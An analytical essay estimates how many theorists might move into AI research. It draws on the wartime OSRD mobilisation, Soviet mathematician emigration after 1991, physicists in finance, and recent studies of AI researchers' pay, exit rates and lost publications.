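Both results are below one half. The theorists would reach 0.5 only if their talent made them about 1.3 to 3 times as productive as established AI researchers with the same preparation. That is possible for people at the top of a demanding field, but nobody has shown that their advantage carries over to AI research. Combining the two studies is also crude, since one follows a few dozen great mathematicians and the other millions of ordinary authors. A starting value of 0.5 looks somewhat optimistic, and 0.25 should be considered seriously.

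The discount would be much larger for theorists who keep their jobs and use only their freed time. If it takes 1,000 hours of study to become useful in AI research, someone who moves completely and studies 50 hours a week is ready in 20 weeks. A theorist who spends all 5.25 freed hours a week studying needs more than three and a half years, and one who spends a fifth of them needs about 18 years.

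The earlier estimate that the group would put the equivalent of 21 full-time researchers into new topics assumed that each theorist would spend about one hour a week on them. Twenty-one people who moved completely could all be useful within five months, but 1,000 people each studying alone for an hour a week would produce almost nothing in an unfamiliar field for many years. Part-timers can avoid most of the study by working with someone who already knows the field, for example by checking a proof for an AI researcher who explains why it matters.

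## Learning from past large moves of scientists

The studies of pivots and prizes follow researchers who change direction one at a time. A few times in the past century, many scientists have changed their work within a few years of one another. These episodes give a rough idea of how many people can move at once, how well their new employers use them, and whether they go back.

### How American scientists went to war

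In June 1940, as German troops overran France, a group of science administrators persuaded President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Their leader was Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution. Roosevelt created a committee with eight members and no other staff. A year later he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and could develop inventions beyond the laboratory. Until then, the federal government had paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*).

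The effort cost $6.2 million in its first financial year, $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third. The total was $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. The table shows some of the larger programmes, with mathematics for comparison. Most of the figures start in 1943, but those for fission, fuzes and medicine cover the whole war.

| Programme | Contracts authorised ($ million) |
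|---|---|
| Radar | 104.5 |
| Rockets | 85.2 |
| Submarine warfare | 33.9 |
| Proximity fuzes, which set off a shell near its target | 26.4 |
| Radar jamming and other radio work | 26.3 |
| Medicine | 24.7 |
| Atomic fission | 18.1 |
| Applied mathematics | 2.5 |

The Manhattan Project grew out of the fission programme. OSRD funded five methods of producing atomic bomb material in parallel because nobody knew which would work. In December 1942 its Chicago group achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, but the reactor would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The remaining problem was mostly engineering. In May 1943 OSRD handed its contracts to the army, which turned the research groups into a production effort.

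Ideas for projects usually came from OSRD's specialists, the armed forces or an allied government. The specialists wrote a plan with possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. His first condition was that the work help win the war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought it was more likely to be ready in time. In medicine, laboratories sent in their own proposals and committees of researchers graded them.

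OSRD contracted out its research instead of running its own laboratories. In the summer of 1940 its founders surveyed universities about their equipment, staff and research. They then gave contracts to the institutions that needed the fewest new people and buildings. A contract named a problem and a date for the final report, but left the method to the researchers. It typically ran for six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Researchers almost always started work on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

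By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists had taken part in OSRD research. These percentages are based on rankings in *American Men of Science*, a biographical directory. They include everyone involved, so they don't show how many had put their other work aside.

The Radiation Laboratory, a radar centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists. Within two months they were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and the staff grew to nearly 4,000. Many were physicists and electrical engineers, whose fields were already close to radar. Scientists understood how radio waves travel and reflect, and a British mission had just brought over the cavity magnetron, the component that made accurate radar practical. These recruits probably faced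 a much smaller pivot penalty than a number theorist who starts training language models.

Fear of the coming war was probably the main reason so many scientists joined war research so early. Later, most had friends or relatives in the armed forces. Money mattered more to the institutions, since the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) reimbursed their overheads as well as the cost of the research. Companies also wanted rights to their inventions, and several refused to sign until OSRD let them apply for the patents themselves.

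### What science gave up, and what lasted

The contractors produced nearly 8,000 inventions and about 2,500 scientific articles, but other research largely stopped. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, wrote that advances in pure science "for the most part were suspended" during the war. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) quotes his explanation that there was only time to use the knowledge already at hand.

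That knowledge had taken decades to build. *The Science Before the War*, an essay from the American think tank R Street, argues that the bomb, radar and the computer all depended on earlier work, most of which scientists had done out of curiosity. If so, the wartime record overstates what a group of scientists can produce after moving, because they relied on existing ideas while few people were developing new ones. A few years without new theory did little harm, but twenty might have. Mathematics and physics should suffer less from losing people to AI companies if AI can prove theorems in their absence, though somebody still has to think of new questions.

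OSRD was meant to be temporary, and its spending fell from $167.5 million in the financial year ending June 1945 to $17.9 million in the next. Most of its scientists had been working for universities, so many had somewhere to return to. Patents suggest that much of the wartime work stopped. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is, the number of electronics inventions rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell almost to its pre-war level, but by 1960 it was ten times that level.

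*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) found the same pattern across the country. It compared combinations of a county and a technology, such as electronics in Middlesex, according to how many of the patents there in the 1940s came from OSRD research. Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in all of them. By 1970, the most heavily funded combinations produced 40 to 50% more patents a year than those with no OSRD funding.

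The growth did not depend on continued federal money, and the firms and inventors from the war effort do not account for it. New firms started up or moved in to be near the others. Similar trends before the war make a coincidence less likely, but OSRD had picked the strongest institutions, and post-war demand for electronics might have favoured the same places anyway. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that the growth was concentrated in counties that had already patented heavily in the same technologies.

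American invention also shifted toward the technologies that OSRD had funded most, where American patenting grew over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970. Moving scientists to a new field can therefore have lasting effects even if most of them later leave it. If theorists spend three years on AI safety and then return to physics, the students they trained and the organisations that formed around them may continue the work.

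### Scientists in the wrong jobs

OSRD chose its researchers for particular problems, but many other scientists served in the armed forces during the war. The army and 31 scientific societies surveyed the societies' members in 1947 to find out how the armed forces had used these scientists. *Scientists in Uniform, World War II* (Delo, 1948) reports on the 15,157 respondents who had served.

The military had used the skills of 45% of them at the right level for at least half of their service. Another 18% had worked in a related field. The remaining 37% had used their training for only a short time or not at all. The results depended heavily on how they had joined:

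| Way into the armed forces | Skills used briefly or not at all |
|---|---|
| Draft | 48.1% |
| Voluntary enlistment | 44.2% |
| Reserves | 35.7% |
| Direct appointment as an officer | 22.7% |

The problem arose partly because the people assigning jobs rarely had any scientific training. Rank was also an obstacle, because a good idea from a scientist who had joined as a private had to pass through a long line of superiors, many of whom could not judge it. In September 1944 the army set up a special unit to place enlisted scientists in technical work, and about 2,000 went through it.

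Psychologists, geographers, engineers and physicists reported the best use of their skills, while biologists, geologists, chemists and mathematicians reported the worst. According to Delo, this was because the armed forces made good use of fields whose applications they already understood, such as engineering, or soon saw as important, such as the physics behind radar.

Only about half of the societies' members returned the questionnaire, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The ratings are also not fully comparable between fields, because engineers and psychologists rated how well their own skills were used, while analysts rated people in other fields based on their assignments. A comparison among 5,283 civil and mechanical engineers avoids the second problem. 75% rated the use of their skills in civilian war work as excellent and 6% as poor or nonexistent. For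 military service, the figures were 34% and 27%.

How productive people are after they move therefore depends on where their employers put them, as well as on how much they have to learn. An AI company that recruits a mathematician by name should place them better than a draft board would. The closest comparison is direct appointment, the route with the lowest share of wasted skills, but more than a fifth of the people appointed this way still hardly used their training. A company may also be less sure how to use a number theorist than a specialist in statistical physics.

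### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

Soviet mathematicians worked in near isolation for decades. The authorities read their letters abroad and required them to get special permission to publish outside the country, and the mathematicians developed different specialities from their American colleagues. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the restrictions disappeared and many mathematicians left, although nobody had planned the move.

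Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, identified 12,224 mathematicians who had been active in the Soviet Union. Of these, 1,051 (8.6%) emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. The group that had defected earlier, mostly around 1980, was only about a tenth the size of the later American group, so most of these moves would probably not have happened without the collapse.

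| | Stayed | Moved to the US | Moved elsewhere | American mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 11,173 | 336 | 715 | 29,392 |
| Average papers, 1978–1991 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Average papers, 1992–2008 | 7.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 6.8 |
| Median number of fields | 2 | 5.5 | 5 | 2 |

The Soviet mathematicians who emigrated had been much more productive than those who stayed. Based on the averages, the 8.6% who left had written about 15% of the group's papers before 1992 and received about a third of the citations to those papers. The citation share may be too high, because the database behind it only counts citations made since 2000, by which time the émigrés were better known in the West. A second database gives 30%, but it is missing most Soviet papers.

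The émigrés' output after 1992 looks even more impressive, but the study could identify people as émigrés only if they kept publishing. A mathematician who moved to New Jersey and became a programmer is missing from the data, while one who stayed in Moscow and stopped publishing remains in it with no new papers. The 8.6% figure therefore also understates how many left the country.

The study assigned people to the country where they published most after 1992, so it doesn't track who later went back. A mathematician who spent two years in America and then returned to Moscow for good would count as never having left.

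The newcomers brought ideas that American mathematicians badly wanted. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years. He asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, for help and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of Americans' citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

In the 1991–92 academic year, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty. In 1991, 12% of new American PhDs in mathematics were unemployed, and the American Mathematical Society partly blamed competition from recent immigrants.

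To measure the overall effect, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians by how closely their earlier mix of fields matched the Soviet one. Allowing for earlier output, a mathematician with a perfectly matching mix published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one whose mix was unrelated. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, or about a third of what the average American mathematician published in that time. Some of the affected mathematicians moved to less prestigious universities, and others stopped publishing.

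The Soviet émigrés' papers roughly replaced papers that American mathematicians would otherwise have written, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. They suggest this was because universities had a limited number of posts and mathematicians had limited time to read new work. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but this gain was smaller than the loss to students whose American advisers worked in fields that Soviet mathematicians favored.

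Displacement like this could also happen in AI. If 100 theorists join AI companies and 60 other people fail to get jobs there as a result, the companies have gained 40 people, plus any difference in ability between the newcomers and the people they displaced. Expanding companies can create new posts, so the effect on jobs should be smaller than in mathematics departments. But newcomers still compete for computing power and senior colleagues' attention.

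### Physicists in finance

Wall Street banks began hiring physicists in the 1980s. Emanuel Derman, a particle theorist, joined Goldman Sachs in 1985. More followed in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War had weakened the case for spending on physics. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator already under construction in Texas. Since banks were hiring physicists before these cuts, the shortage of jobs in physics can't fully explain the move to finance.

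The Black–Scholes equation, which banks use to price options, becomes the equation for heat flow through a solid after a change of variables. A physicist who had spent years solving such equations could therefore be useful in finance before learning much about markets. Many theorists could enter AI in a similar way, through problems that need mathematics they already know.

Much of the evidence comes from individual careers, so we can't get a reliable base rate from this case. The move into banking was probably harder to reverse than the wartime move. Wartime scientists had all stopped publishing at about the same time and returned together, but a physicist who came back from a bank after five years had to compete for posts with people who had published throughout.

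### Why the ablest go to the same place

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, offer a model that fits the move into finance. In it, people can work for a wage or run a firm. Someone who runs a firm earns:

profit = s × A × F(H) − w × H

Here s is the technology available to everyone, A is the founder's ability, H is the labour the founder hires, F(H) shows how output grows with labour, and w is the wage. Ability multiplies the output of the whole firm, so a more able founder gets more from each worker and hires more of them.

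For example, let s and w both be 1 and let F(H) be 2√H. A founder with an ability of 1 does best by hiring one unit of labour, which gives an output of 2 and a profit of 1. A founder with an ability of 2 does best by hiring four units, which gives an output of 8 and a profit of 4. Doubling ability quadruples a founder's profit but only doubles an employee's wage, so the most able people run firms.

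Now suppose there is a second industry in which firms can grow larger before extra workers stop being worth hiring. With suitable prices, profit might be A² in the first industry and A⁴/4 in the second:

| Ability | Profit in the first industry | Profit in the second industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 20.25 |

Everyone with an ability above 2 chooses the second industry. Larger markets attract able people in a similar way, and so do contracts that let them keep more of what their ability earns. Murphy and colleagues note that a great all-round athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player than the best volleyball player, because far more people pay to watch tennis.

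This may not be best for society, because in the model each industry's technology improves at a rate set by the most able person in it. Suppose there are two industries and four people, who could improve either industry's technology by 10%, 9%, 8% and 5% a year. If the first three people choose the same industry, it advances by 10% a year and the other by 5%. If the second person chose the other industry instead, it would advance by 9% and the first would still advance by 10%. But the second person earns more by choosing the same industry as the first.

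In practice the second-best person in a field also contributes something, so the loss is smaller than in this example. Murphy and colleagues argue that some loss should remain, because the most profitable grouping of talent need not be the most useful one. They also consider activities that mainly transfer wealth between people, including much of financial trading, though they accept that trading also makes prices more accurate.

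Murphy and colleagues' evidence for the harm to society is weak. Across 91 countries, economic growth was about 0.5 percentage points a year faster where the share of college students in engineering was ten points higher. Growth was about 0.3 points slower where the share in law was ten points higher, though that result could easily be chance. When they accounted for investment, schooling and other factors, the link with engineering disappeared in the full sample but partly remained in countries with many students. They accept that engineering may simply attract more students in countries that are already doing well.

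Another version of the model seems to fit AI better. In this version, the number of firms in a booming industry is fixed for a while, so people compete for places in them. The most able people win because they can produce the most there, and in exchange for their places they let the owners keep part of what they produce. Their arrival speeds up the industry's progress, which makes it more attractive to other able people. In AI, only a few companies have the computing power for the largest experiments, so leading researchers who want to run them have few places to go.

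The model assumes that ability is general and that people go where they earn most. An outstanding number theorist's talent may be worth little elsewhere, like that of the singers and basketball players whom Murphy and colleagues treat as exceptions. If AI takes over the specialised technique, more of the theorist's remaining value may lie in general abilities such as judgement, which other industries can also use. But the examples of Tsimerman and the earlier Fields medallists suggest that money does not decide every move.

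### Which conditions hold for AI

The table compares the conditions behind these moves with those in AI in 2026.

| Condition | Second World War | Soviet mathematicians | Physicists in finance | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Yes | No | No | Partly, as some researchers fear AI but many disagree |
| Central direction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Money | Mainly for research | Jobs and funding abroad | High pay | Both high pay and money for research |
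| Lost jobs at home | No | Research funding collapsed | Partly | Rarely, though AI has solved some people's main problems |
| End date | Yes | No | No | No |

AI fully meets only one of the five conditions, money. It partly meets the condition of a shared threat, but this threat does not unite people as the war did. In 1941 nearly everyone who feared Germany could agree that better radar would help. Today one mathematician who is worried about AI may join an AI company to make the technology safer, while another may refuse to work for any AI company.

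The clearest difference from the war is the lack of central direction. OSRD did not force leading scientists into its laboratories, but it set priorities among problems and ranked projects that competed for scarce materials or top scientists. It could put people on radar, malaria and fuzes at the same time, and it closed its synthetic penicillin programme once natural penicillin was plentiful. Leading AI experts choose between competing firms, and no agency assigns them or checks whether an important problem has too few people. If Murphy and colleagues are right, experts who choose freely will tend to crowd into the same work.

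Competition also limits what researchers can share. OSRD also restricted information, for security reasons, but its leaders could see all the contractors' results and pass on what mattered. An AI company has good reason to keep a useful discovery from its rivals, so several talented groups may spend months on the same problem.

Gross and Sampat warn against applying the wartime model too widely. They think it best suits acute crises that raise many urgent problems at once. They doubt how well it would fit climate change, where private firms would have to adopt most of the inventions. The same doubt applies to AI companies, because they serve many customers who want different things, whereas during the war the armed forces were the main customer and could quickly test a new device in battle. Gross and Sampat also note that much of the history comes from people who ran OSRD and had their own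 views on how governments should fund science.

Applied to the 1,000 theorists, the two moves with usable figures give very different results:

- At the wartime rate for physicists, 780 would be involved in AI research within about 16 months, though some of them only part-time.
- At the rate for Soviet mathematicians, 86 would move, spread over several years.

The Soviet rate is the better starting point because that move also had no central direction and no end date. The true figure for leading theorists could be higher, since the most productive mathematicians were the most likely to leave. It could also be lower, since a tenured professor today is under much less pressure to leave than a mathematician in Moscow was in 1992. Nobody has measured either effect. The Soviet rate gives some support to the earlier assumption that 100 of the 1,000 would move completely.

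Among scientists whom the armed forces appointed directly as officers, 23% ended up in jobs that hardly used their skills. If the same happens to 23% of the 86, 66 remain. If those 66 are half as productive as established researchers, as assumed earlier for the first three years, they add the equivalent of 33 established researchers. Counting the other 20 as adding nothing is slightly too harsh, and the figure does not subtract anyone the newcomers displace.

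## Weighing what draws researchers to AI companies

Academics who work on AI have been able to choose between universities and companies for two decades. Their records show what share leave academia each year, how that share changed as pay rose, and what those who left did afterwards. With some adjustment, these figures give a starting estimate for theorists in other fields.

### Who left, and what companies paid

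Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to confidential US Census Bureau records of their jobs and earnings from 2001 to 2021. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, so it includes hospitals as well as companies such as Google.

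| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at the top 1% mark, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Pay at the top 1% mark, universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Academics under 40 who left for industry in the year | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Academics aged 40 or over who left for industry in the year | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Pay is in 2015 dollars and includes shares researchers had received and options they had exercised. It excludes unexercised options and later gains in share prices, so the industry figure is probably too low.

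The gap in top pay grew about fivefold, while the exit rates only about doubled. Few academics could expect to earn $1.94 million, so most faced a much smaller gap. Some may also have valued tenure or teaching more than any likely raise.

The rate for the under-40s is easy to misread because the study counts anyone who has published a paper as a researcher. A doctoral student who graduates and joins Amazon can therefore count as an academic leaving for industry. Most leading theorists have permanent posts, so 1.1% is the better guide to how they might have behaved in 2021. That rate also includes moves unrelated to AI companies, because leavers over 45 often went into healthcare.

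### What changed after the move

People who change jobs often get a raise and lose some working time wherever they go. Comparing leavers with academics who stayed put would mix these effects with the effect of industry itself. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared academics who went to industry with academics who changed jobs within higher education, matching them by field, age and year:

effect of industry = change among those who left for industry − change among those who moved within academia

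Three years after the move, the leavers published about 65% fewer papers a year than this comparison implies they otherwise would have, and they obtained 6.3 times as many patents. The absolute gain in patents is small because the leavers had few to begin with. Before moving, the average leaver published 2.09 papers and obtained 0.06 patents a year. Applying the estimated changes to those averages gives about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents a year, a loss of more than one paper and a gain of about a third of a patent. The patent estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18 times.

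Pay for researchers who left for industry rose 63% more than the comparison group's. But the leavers started out earning about 37% less, probably because more of them were junior, so on average the raise only brought the two groups roughly level. Among scientists in all fields, the extra raise from going to industry was 23%. A physicist without AI experience might have expected an extra raise closer to 23%, at least until 2021.

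The comparison can't remove every difference between the groups. Someone tired of writing papers might have chosen industry for that reason and would have published less anyway. The study also included only leavers who spent four years in industry, which excludes those who tried it briefly and went back.

### What conference decisions reveal

Exit rates reflect both how many academics want to leave and how many companies want to hire them. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) isolates part of the demand from companies.

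Researchers matched the conference papers of about 150,000 computer scientists to online professional profiles. Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, 26% were on the tenure track three years later and 5% worked for one of six large technology firms: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%. People with AI papers were especially likely to join the six firms, but they may have written about AI because they already wanted such a job.

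The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Referees score papers from 1 to 10, and a 6 means "marginally accept". ICLR accepted most papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most that averaged below 5. For papers in between, the outcome depended heavily on the editor. A 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, found that a second editor would have rejected 60% of the accepted papers.

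Two authors with similar papers and careers can therefore get different decisions partly by luck. Miserocchi and colleagues used about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. For each rejected author they estimated p, the chance of acceptance given the paper's scores and the author's age, education, publications and earlier jobs. They then gave that author a weight of

p ÷ (1 − p)

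A rejected author who had a 75% chance of acceptance gets a weight of 3, and one who had a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25. This weighting makes the rejected authors similar to the accepted ones on average, and the study compares how the two groups' careers changed after the decision.

Among authors who were not already at one of the six firms, acceptance raised the chance of working there by 2.9 percentage points a year later and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years, and only about 2 points for other academics. Accepted papers still averaged 0.38 points higher after weighting, so a small part of the effect may come from better work.

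Acceptance by a conference mainly helps employers learn about a researcher and gives recruiters a chance to meet them, but it barely changes the researcher's abilities or wishes. So the result suggests that some young researchers would have gone to a top firm earlier if one had noticed them. Researchers as prominent as Fields medallists get noticed without a conference, so the limit for them is more likely to be their own willingness to go.

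Among students and postdocs, acceptance moved men towards the six firms but women towards tenure-track jobs, by about 7 points one to two years later. The estimates for women are less precise because there were only 728 of them. Still, the apparent difference suggests that the offers people get, or what they want from a job, also matter a lot.

### What the companies gain

Companies may pay so much because researchers with elite training raise company output. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and followed about 22,000 of their former students and postdocs who took jobs in the United States. It then compared the output of listed companies that hired these people with the output expected from the companies' capital, workforce and research spending.

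Baviskar and colleagues' headline result is that doubling the number of elite graduates hired raises productivity by 8 to 13%. But their estimates are elasticities, mostly between 0.08 and 0.13, so doubling multiplies output by between 2^0.08 and 2^0.13, a gain of about 6 to 9%. That is still large, but some of it may reflect firms hiring elite graduates because they already expect to grow, which the researchers say they cannot fully rule out.

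Among graduates working in industry, the share at the largest technology firms doubled from about 10% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2023, but almost four-fifths still worked for other employers. This weakens the idea that talented people always crowd into one place, although the study covers people with elite teachers, not only the very best of them.

The productivity gain comes from people trained at the frontier of AI, and a number theorist has no such training. A company might hire the theorist for other reasons, such as mathematical ability or reputation. Tiku notes that recruiting a well-known academic also gives a company some of the authority of an outside expert.

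### Telling the motives apart

An offer from an AI company usually combines high pay, computing power, private data and strong colleagues, so a researcher's decision to accept doesn't show which mattered most. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports that Sarah Soule, who runs Stanford's business school, fears losing professors to companies that offer both computing power and the prospect of a lucrative share listing.

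Professors often stress compute. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that if he had industry's resources, he would find it very hard to go back to a university and work with graduate students who have very little equipment, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese news report from 2026. His colleague Anca Dragan said when she joined Google DeepMind that she needed its data, compute and budget for research on the safety of the most advanced models, according to 爱范儿. Academic laboratories independently built about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s, but their share fell below 10% in the 2020s.

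Researchers' stated reasons for joining AI companies deserve some caution, because it is more respectable to say they are leaving for better equipment, or to protect the world, than for money. Evidence of what researchers choose when jobs offer pay, equipment and mission separately would be more convincing.

| Motive | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Pay | Academics refuse posts that offer the same compute and colleagues at a university salary |
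| Experiment compute and data | Fewer people leave universities that receive large computing grants but keep salaries unchanged |
| Colleagues | A researcher becomes more likely to leave after a close co-author does, compared with others in the same subfield |
| Mission | Researchers accept lower pay to work on a particular problem and resign if the company drops it |
| Fear that one's field is ending | Departures rise in subfields where AI has solved the main problems, but not in similar ones where it has not |

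Nobody has run all of these tests, and the existing studies help only a little. Top pay in industry began to climb in the early 2010s, just as companies were building much larger computing systems, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two drew researchers. Geoffrey Hinton joined Google in 2013 with two of his graduate students, which fits the idea that people follow colleagues. But Google bought the start-up that came out of his laboratory, so the move also brought money and facilities.

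Recent hires from outside computer science are a rough test of whether compute draws researchers to AI companies. These companies have recruited economists and philosophers, who seldom need to train large models, so compute for experiments can't be the main attraction for most of them. Data might be, though. For example, an economist who studies AI and jobs might want to see how millions of people use a chatbot.

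Theorists in mathematics and physics decide first whether to work on AI and then where to do it, and different motives may matter for each decision. A number theorist who stays in number theory has little use for thousands of chips, so compute is a weak reason to change subject. Interest, worry about AI or the loss of an old problem seem more likely reasons. Once a theorist has decided to work on AI, compute, data and pay all favour a company. If this is right, giving universities more computing power would keep some theorists in universities but not in their old fields.

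The last row of the table matters most for estimating the effect of automation, because the other four motives existed before AI could prove theorems. Researchers could test for this effect using OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October 2026, by comparing departures from the subfields it affected most with departures from similar, unaffected subfields. They would have to wait a year or two, since professors rarely resign in the middle of a teaching year, and by then AI may have affected the comparison group too.

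### The case for staying out

Some academics have turned the companies down. Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explain their decision in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026). They worry that AI expertise is collecting in a "Silicon Tower", which could leave society with too few independent people who understand the technology well enough to govern it.

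Company employees can also lose control over what they publish. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics have sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He compared this to working for Exxon and wanting to write freely about climate change. Carson chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and employees of leading AI companies, so he is not obviously hostile to the industry. But his account is hard to check because he did not name the firms.

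The fall in publications is better documented. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the output of those who joined the firms had fallen by 57% relative to that of the academics, close to what Akcigit and colleagues found with different data. Miserocchi and colleagues roughly estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 other computer science papers a year because researchers choose these firms over universities. The estimate could be too high or too low, because the recruits' output was rising unusually fast before they moved.

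An engineer who spends a year making a product work may have nothing to publish, so missing papers do not prove that anyone suppressed a finding. The loss matters more in areas where outsiders rely on independent checks, and Miserocchi and colleagues found some of the largest declines in security and robotics. If most people who could test whether surgical robots are safe work for the companies that make them, hospitals have fewer independent experts to ask.

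Studies have reached different conclusions about the quality of what researchers publish after moving to companies. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that their work tended to become less novel and have less impact. Miserocchi and colleagues found that recruits to the six firms became more likely to produce highly cited AI papers and less likely to produce highly cited work in the rest of computer science. The studies use different data and measures, and neither measures the quality of work that companies don't publish.

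Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, raises a problem that affects researchers who never leave academia. He told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic in the future. A student who hopes to work there may avoid a project that would embarrass the company, without being asked. Casper has publicly promised never to work for a big technology company. His argument is plausible, but it is very hard to count the projects people never started. One possible test is whether researchers become more critical of a company after it stops hiring in their field.

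### Replies from those who go

Many recruits have kept their university posts. Jacob Tsimerman and the three economists whom Google and Anthropic hired in 2026 all took leave. A professor who can return to a university can refuse an unwelcome instruction more easily than someone with no other job, and can later teach students what they learned at the company.

Leave works only if people go back to their universities. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. In the Census data, about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia were still in industry five years later. That group includes new graduates who had no post to return to, so professors on leave may return more often. During a long leave, though, the university may not be able to hire a permanent replacement.

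The other reply is that insiders can study things outsiders can't. Chandar and Frazier acknowledge that people inside the companies use models months ahead of those available to the public. Someone who wants to find dangerous behaviour in a new model before its release has to work for the developer or get its permission. Dragan requested compute and data for this sort of work.

For economists the advantage is less clear. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, told Tiku that data on how people use a chatbot are little help in predicting who is about to lose a job. Employers' hiring records might be more useful, but AI companies don't have those.

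Access helps the public only if the company lets researchers report what they find. Google and Anthropic both say their economic research is meant to inform decision-makers, and Anthropic says it is meant to do so even when the findings make AI look bad. A contract that gives recruits the right to publish after a fixed delay, with exceptions for security, would be a stronger safeguard. Without such a contract, a researcher who wants to inform the public should probably value independence more, while one who wants to change how a company builds its models has a good reason to work there.

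### Two ways to misuse these figures

The data on researchers' moves to companies is out of date. The Census records end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the ICLR study follows people who first submitted by 2020. The six firms in that study do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Top pay has risen sharply since then. Nature's *Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future* mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. Even after inflation, that is more than 20 times the top-1% annual pay of 2021. One offer is weak evidence of typical pay, but the old exit rates probably understate how strongly companies attract AI specialists today.

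The second error is to treat AI specialists as if they were mathematicians or physicists. A computer-vision professor who joins Google can continue much the same research, while a number theorist has to change field, so the old exit rates are too high for theorists. The two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### One hundred who leave and nine hundred who stay

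Assume that 100 of the 1,000 theorists leave outright for AI companies. The exit rates give some idea of how long this would take:

years until 100 have left = ln(0.9) ÷ ln(1 − yearly exit rate)

- At 1.1%, the rate for AI academics aged 40 or over, it takes about nine and a half years.
- At 3.4%, the rate for all AI academics in 2021, it takes three years.
- At 6.6%, the rate for those under 40, it takes a year and a half.

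For 100 to leave within five years, the departure rate would have to average 2.1%, nearly twice the rate among the older AI academics. That is possible with today's offers, but it is a guess.

Some of the 100 would have left even if AI had automated none of their work. At 1.1% a year, 54 would leave in five years, so automation would account for only the other 46. Companies had less use for pure theorists than for AI specialists before 2021, so the number who would have left anyway is probably lower than 54.

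The other 900 theorists stay and each gain 5.25 freed hours a week, for a total of 4,725 hours, almost as many as the 5,000 that the 100 leavers bring. But if they give only a fifth of that time to AI, they contribute 945 hours a week, or about an hour each. Even a fifth is generous, because the earlier estimate allowed a fifth for all new topics together.

Part-time work for a company lies between the two. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of AI academics held a second job outside academia in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% before. The true figure is probably higher, because the records miss most consulting. If the same share of the 900 worked ten hours a week for a company, that would be about 104 people.

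| Group | Hours on AI per week | Full-time equivalent | Time for each person to complete 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who leave outright | 5,000 | 100 | 20 weeks |
| 104 who take a second job for ten hours a week | 1,040 | 21 | About 2 years |
| 900 who each give a fifth of their freed time | 945 | 19 | About 18 years |

The last two groups supply almost the same number of hours, but only the part-time employees are likely to learn enough to be useful within a few years. Their jobs would take nearly twice as many hours as automation frees, so they would have to cut back on research or teaching.

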